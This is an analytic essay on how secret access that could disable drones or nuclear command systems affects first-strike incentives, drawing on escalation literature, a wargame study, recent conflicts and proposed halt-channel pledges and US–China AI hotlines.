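Suppose that peace costs a country nothing and being struck first costs it 100. Striking first costs 20 if it disables the enemy's forces and 100 if it doesn't. If s is the chance that the disabling works, striking first costs on average

20s + 100(1 − s) = 100 − 80s

If q is the feared chance that the enemy will attack, waiting costs 100q. Striking first is therefore cheaper when

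q > 1 − 0.8s

| Chance that the disabling works | Feared chance of attack above which striking pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 90% | 28% |

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". When it is low, an ambiguous warning, which every warning system occasionally produces, can make an attack look rational. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have done great harm if fired first, but Soviet missiles and bombers could easily have destroyed them on the ground. Deploying them would therefore have given Soviet leaders more reason to strike early while adding little to deterrence. A drone fleet that an enemy can switch off is also powerful if used first but vulnerable before then.

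Each government's fear of being attacked can also increase the other's. Suppose each has a 6 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and every percentage point of fear that the other will attack adds half a point to that chance. Both chances settle at 12 per cent. If every point of fear adds 0.8 points instead, they settle at 30 per cent, which is above the 28 per cent threshold in the table.

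Suppose that, instead of striking or waiting, a frightened government can disperse its drones or switch them to a spare control channel. This precaution halves the harm from an attack but adds a fixed loss of 5. Its expected loss is 5 + 50q, compared with 28 for a first strike with a 90 per cent chance of success, so striking is better only when q exceeds 46 per cent.

The frightened side has a reason to attack only if it would gain something by going first. If it cannot disable its rival, and attacking would leave it as badly off as being attacked, its threshold stays at 100 per cent however vulnerable it is. If firing its weapons before it loses them would reduce the harm it suffers from 100 to 70, the threshold is 70 per cent.

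### How long secret access lasts

The chance of success is probably lower than an attacker would like. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) thinks that a cyber "kill switch" for an enemy's nuclear command systems is fanciful, and that the best an attacker could hope for is a "pause button". Given time, the owner could find a way to send orders without the damaged computers. Nuclear states also probably have several overlapping command systems, so an attack would delay some weapons for longer than others. The attacker can't test the attack on the real target beforehand, because the owner might notice and fix the vulnerability.

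For example, suppose an attacker planted access a year ago, and each month there was a 2 per cent chance that a routine update removed it. The chance that the access is still there is 78 per cent. If it then works 80 per cent of the time, and the effect lasts long enough in 70 per cent of those cases, the overall chance of success is 44 per cent. Striking first is worthwhile only if the feared chance of attack exceeds 65 per cent.

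Drone fleets may be easier to disable than nuclear forces. Vignard's paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, points out that one software flaw may exist in every weapon of a class. People further removed from a weapon's operation may also take longer to notice the flaw, and a long mission out of contact gives an enemy more time to find and use it. Acton's scepticism about a permanent off-switch is therefore less reassuring for an army with one type of drone and no backup command system.

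### An advantage that nobody can display

A country can display its missiles without making them much less dangerous, but if it revealed a flaw that would disable a rival's forces, the rival would fix it. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that this need for secrecy makes access to a rival's systems more useful for fighting than for deterrence, and that such secret access can cause a war even when neither side fears a surprise attack.

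Their argument rests on a theory of bargaining, which a numerical example can illustrate. Two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. Both think that country A would win with 40 per cent probability and country B with 60 per cent. A will accept any share of the territory above 20, and B any share above 40, so they can agree. Then A finds a way to switch off B's drones, which raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent. A now wants at least 70. B doesn't know this and still wants at least 40, so no division satisfies both. If A revealed the flaw, B would settle for almost nothing, but only until it had repaired its drones.

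Gartzke and Lindsay set out what may happen in a nuclear crisis, depending on whether the attacker has access and what the target discovers:

| What the target finds | The enemy has access | The enemy has no access |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | War, because the target overrates its strength | Deterrence holds |
| A breach it can't repair in time | The target gives way, or uses its weapons early | The enemy's bluff works, or the target uses its weapons early |
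| A breach it has repaired, or thinks it has | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

They consider a strong state facing a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, the most dangerous pair, because the strong state is more likely to gain access and the weak one is less likely to notice. Some access, such as an implant in a part that technicians cannot easily reach, can survive disclosure for a while. The attacker could then use it to extract concessions, though the target could go back on them after making repairs.

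A Cold War plan called CANOPY WING suggests that governments have taken such attacks seriously. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, the United States planned to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to use computer-simulated voices to send false commands to Soviet aircraft and submarines. This account is hard to check because the documents reached the public through a hostile intelligence service. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the plan made sense only as part of a first strike, because a blinded enemy would eventually recover and expect the worst.

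### What 580 players did in a wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested the competing theories in a war game with 580 players. They formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state. An equally strong neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region of that state and then invaded. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had a cyber tool that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such a tool against them. The remaining teams faced both situations or neither.

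| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert during the revolt | Used nuclear weapons after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Could disable the neighbour | 41% | 21% |
| Could disable the neighbour and was vulnerable itself | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable itself | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Vulnerable teams did not rush to strike. Among players on vulnerable teams without a tool of their own, 60 per cent in the first stage and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Several doubted that their weapons would work. Teams that could disable the enemy were bolder. After the invasion, 82 per cent of the teams that had the tool but were not vulnerable used it, as did 92 per cent of those that had it and were vulnerable. More than 30 per cent of the teams without the tool included one in their plans anyway.

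The players also tended to overrate their own team's tool and underrate the neighbour's, although the researchers had described both in nearly identical words, including the same uncertainties. In the earlier example, leaders who believed their chance of success was 90 per cent when it was really 44 per cent would put the expected loss from striking first at 28 instead of 65.

The game tests attitudes better than it tests real decisions. Most players were Americans, no live opponent answered their moves, and 21 per cent of one group is only about six teams. The players were also deciding about nuclear weapons, which most were determined not to use first, and leaders may be less reluctant to send drones. Despite these limits, the results suggest that confidence in an off-switch is more dangerous than fear of one.

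Fear, by contrast, led some vulnerable teams to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to hand the decision to a machine, to make sure they could still retaliate. Acton expects real governments to feel the same temptation, and notes that they might remove the coded locks from nuclear weapons in case an enemy hacked the locks. An army that worries about forged halt orders could likewise take the halt receivers out of its drones. The enemy could then no longer stop the drones with a forgery, but the army couldn't recall them if the crisis ended.

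### Launch on warning and false alarms

Nuclear planners worried about losing their missiles on the ground long before hacking was a concern. One response was to launch on warning, before the first enemy warhead landed. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) trace the American debate over this option. Radars deployed in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, reportedly said the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived.

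By the late 1970s, the US war plan included the option to launch on warning. In autumn 1979 William Odom, a White House aide, argued for removing it because the warning systems were not good enough and the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. On 9 November that year, the North American air defence command received a false warning of a Soviet attack. President Reagan later issued a directive that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but should leave Soviet planners unsure how it would respond.

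Warning systems face the same kind of trade-off as halt mechanisms. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* gives the example of a system that can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or the reverse.

Suspected cyber attacks make this problem worse. A false warning of missiles ends when the missiles fail to arrive, but Acton points out that a government may find no sign of a cyber attack and still suspect one. It may also blame an enemy for an ordinary breakdown. Suppose a drone force's control network breaks down by itself on 5 per cent of days, and an enemy attack would always make it fail. If the daily chance of an attack is 0.5 per cent, the chance that an attack caused a given failure is about 9 per cent. In a tense week, when the daily chance of an attack is 2 per cent, that rises to 29 per cent. A routine fault could then push a government over the 28 per cent threshold.

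The government may also blame the wrong enemy. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, American officials discovered that someone had broken into military networks, and assumed that Iraq was responsible. The intruders were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States.

A remote halt could make launch on warning less dangerous. Frankel calculated that it would give leaders about 20 more minutes, the missiles' flight time, to find out whether the warning was real. But this safeguard depends on keeping the destruct codes secret.

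### Command systems that serve two purposes

An army that attacks an enemy's communications only to win a conventional battle may still appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) explains that the United States, and probably Russia and China, increasingly use the same satellites, radars and radio links for nuclear and conventional forces. All three have war plans that include attacks on such systems. The United States has also reduced its backups for these systems since the Cold War.

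If an army sends halt orders to its drones through a satellite that also carries nuclear orders, jamming the satellite threatens both. In 2018 the United States publicly said it might respond with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command systems. Acton considered the threat disproportionate and likely to sound like bluster. In 2019 China appeared to be considering launching its nuclear weapons under attack, at least during a crisis, which would make the loss of a warning satellite more alarming.

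Even spying inside an enemy's network can be dangerous, because malware that reads messages may be hard to tell apart from malware that blocks them. During a crisis, the network's owner may have to respond before its engineers have finished examining the malware. A separate channel for halt orders would reduce the confusion, because an attack on it would not affect nuclear orders. The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* argues that armed forces plan attacks on enemy communications without allowing for the escalation that may follow.

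### Disabling attacks in recent wars

The best-confirmed disabling attack at the start of a recent war took place on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used, but Ukraine's forces kept fighting. The network's owner, Viasat, confirmed the attack, and the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

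American claims about Venezuela are harder to assess. On 3 January 2026 American forces flew into Caracas and seized President Maduro. President Trump said American expertise had turned off the city's lights, and later said a secret weapon, the "discombobulator", had kept Venezuelan crews from firing their missiles. General Dan Caine, the top American officer, confirmed that cyber and space units had helped clear a path for the aircraft. But American aircraft also bombed air defences, ground fire hit at least one helicopter, and officials told reporters that some of Venezuela's Russian-made systems were not connected to radar. Nobody has published evidence that the secret weapon stopped a missile.

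When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Caine again credited cyber and space units, this time with disrupting Iranian communications and sensors at the outset. The disruption was clearly incomplete, since Iran fired missiles at Israel and Gulf states the same day. A hacked Iranian prayer app also sent messages urging soldiers to lay down their arms, but there is no good evidence that any unit obeyed. In late September, ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the war as stalled.

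In each of these operations the attacker disabled enemy systems and also used bombs, missiles or troops. The public record does not show whether confidence that the disabling would work influenced the decision to attack. Neither Venezuela nor Iran struck first, although each had watched American forces gather nearby for weeks. Both were much weaker than the United States and had little to gain by starting a war, so their restraint is weak evidence of how two equally matched drone forces would behave.

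Disabling attacks could in principle save lives by replacing bombing. Suppose a war that begins with bombing kills 1,000 people, and one that begins with disabling kills 400. If the yearly chance of war is 2 per cent in both cases, disabling reduces the average number of deaths from 20 a year to 8. If disabling makes leaders so confident that the chance of war exceeds 5 per cent, it causes more deaths than it prevents. The wargame gives only mixed support for the idea that disabling would replace bombing. Of the 39 teams whose plans described using the tool to keep the neighbour from launching, 19 combined it with other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Only four teams planned such attacks without the tool.

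### Making halts harder to attack

A more secure halt mechanism reduces the reward for attacking first. In the opening example, lowering the chance of a successful disabling attack from 90 to 50 per cent raises the threshold from 28 to 60 per cent. Ellsberg recommended protecting weapons in ways that don't make them much better at striking first, such as putting missiles on submarines. Authenticated halt orders and varied suppliers fit that recommendation because they protect a drone fleet without adding to its firepower.

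The protection can deter an attack only if the rival knows about it. Gartzke and Lindsay suggest that owners advertise their spare communications and their ability to operate after a cyber attack. An army can do this safely by revealing that it has several independent halt receivers and what they reject, while keeping the keys secret. Schneider and colleagues also expect stronger networks to make attackers less sure of success, and in their game uncertainty encouraged restraint.

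### Pledges to leave halt channels alone

Governments could also promise not to attack each other's halt mechanisms. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone could monitor such a ban, since the attacks depend on deception. Acton agrees that inspectors could not verify it but thinks fear of retaliation might deter violations, because each side would be scanning its own networks and could respond to an intrusion in kind. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and three years later an American intelligence agency assessed that Chinese hacking had decreased, though the agreement had not been tested in a war.

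Suppose a government gains 80 by breaking the pledge if the other side doesn't notice in time, and loses 40 through retaliation if the other side does. It will then keep its word only if the chance of being caught is above two in three. At the start of a major war, the threat of retaliation does little to deter either side, because both expect to attack each other's networks anyway.

Jamming halt orders and forging them call for separate promises. An army would give up little by promising not to jam them, since it seldom wants to keep enemy drones fighting, but a promise not to forge them would give up a military advantage that is lawful in most cases. Governments could start with the promise about jamming, which would be easier to keep if halt orders had their own channel. If attack orders used the same channel, the promise would protect them too, which no army would accept.

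Frankel argues that rivals have a reason to cooperate because each benefits if the other can stop its own mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that an enemy's weapons attack a country by accident, causing 100 units of damage. If the enemy can stop 90 per cent of these attacks, the country avoids an average of 0.45 units of damage a year. It loses that protection if it forges stand-down orders and the enemy removes its halt receivers in response. Frankel proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union share satellites for sending destruct signals, with each country's secret equipment in a separate package. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) similarly argues that cooperating with an enemy against surprise attack can improve a country's own military position.

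Smaller steps may be more realistic. Acton proposes that governments assure one another that only a head of state or government can approve a cyber operation against nuclear command systems. War on the Rocks suggests limiting behaviour instead of counting weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. A similar agreement for drones could set out how each side marks a halt channel and whom it calls when the channel fails.

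### Hotlines and the US–China talks

The United States and China have started to set up a way to make such calls. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications. The presidents' summit that month produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports a proposal for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, but also describes deep mistrust.

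Much was still undecided in mid-November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also did not specify whether a runaway military drone would count as an incident.

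A hotline is most useful to a government that has lost control of its own weapon, such as a drone. The government can tell the other side where the drone is, how to recognise it and that it may be shot down, and the other side can check most of this by radar. A denial of sabotage is harder to check. If China's drones stopped responding during a crisis and Washington denied involvement, Beijing would have little reason to believe it without technical evidence, and providing that evidence might reveal how much American intelligence knew about the drones. The hotline also needs authentication as strong as any halt order's, because a third party that wanted a war could otherwise use it to send a false warning.
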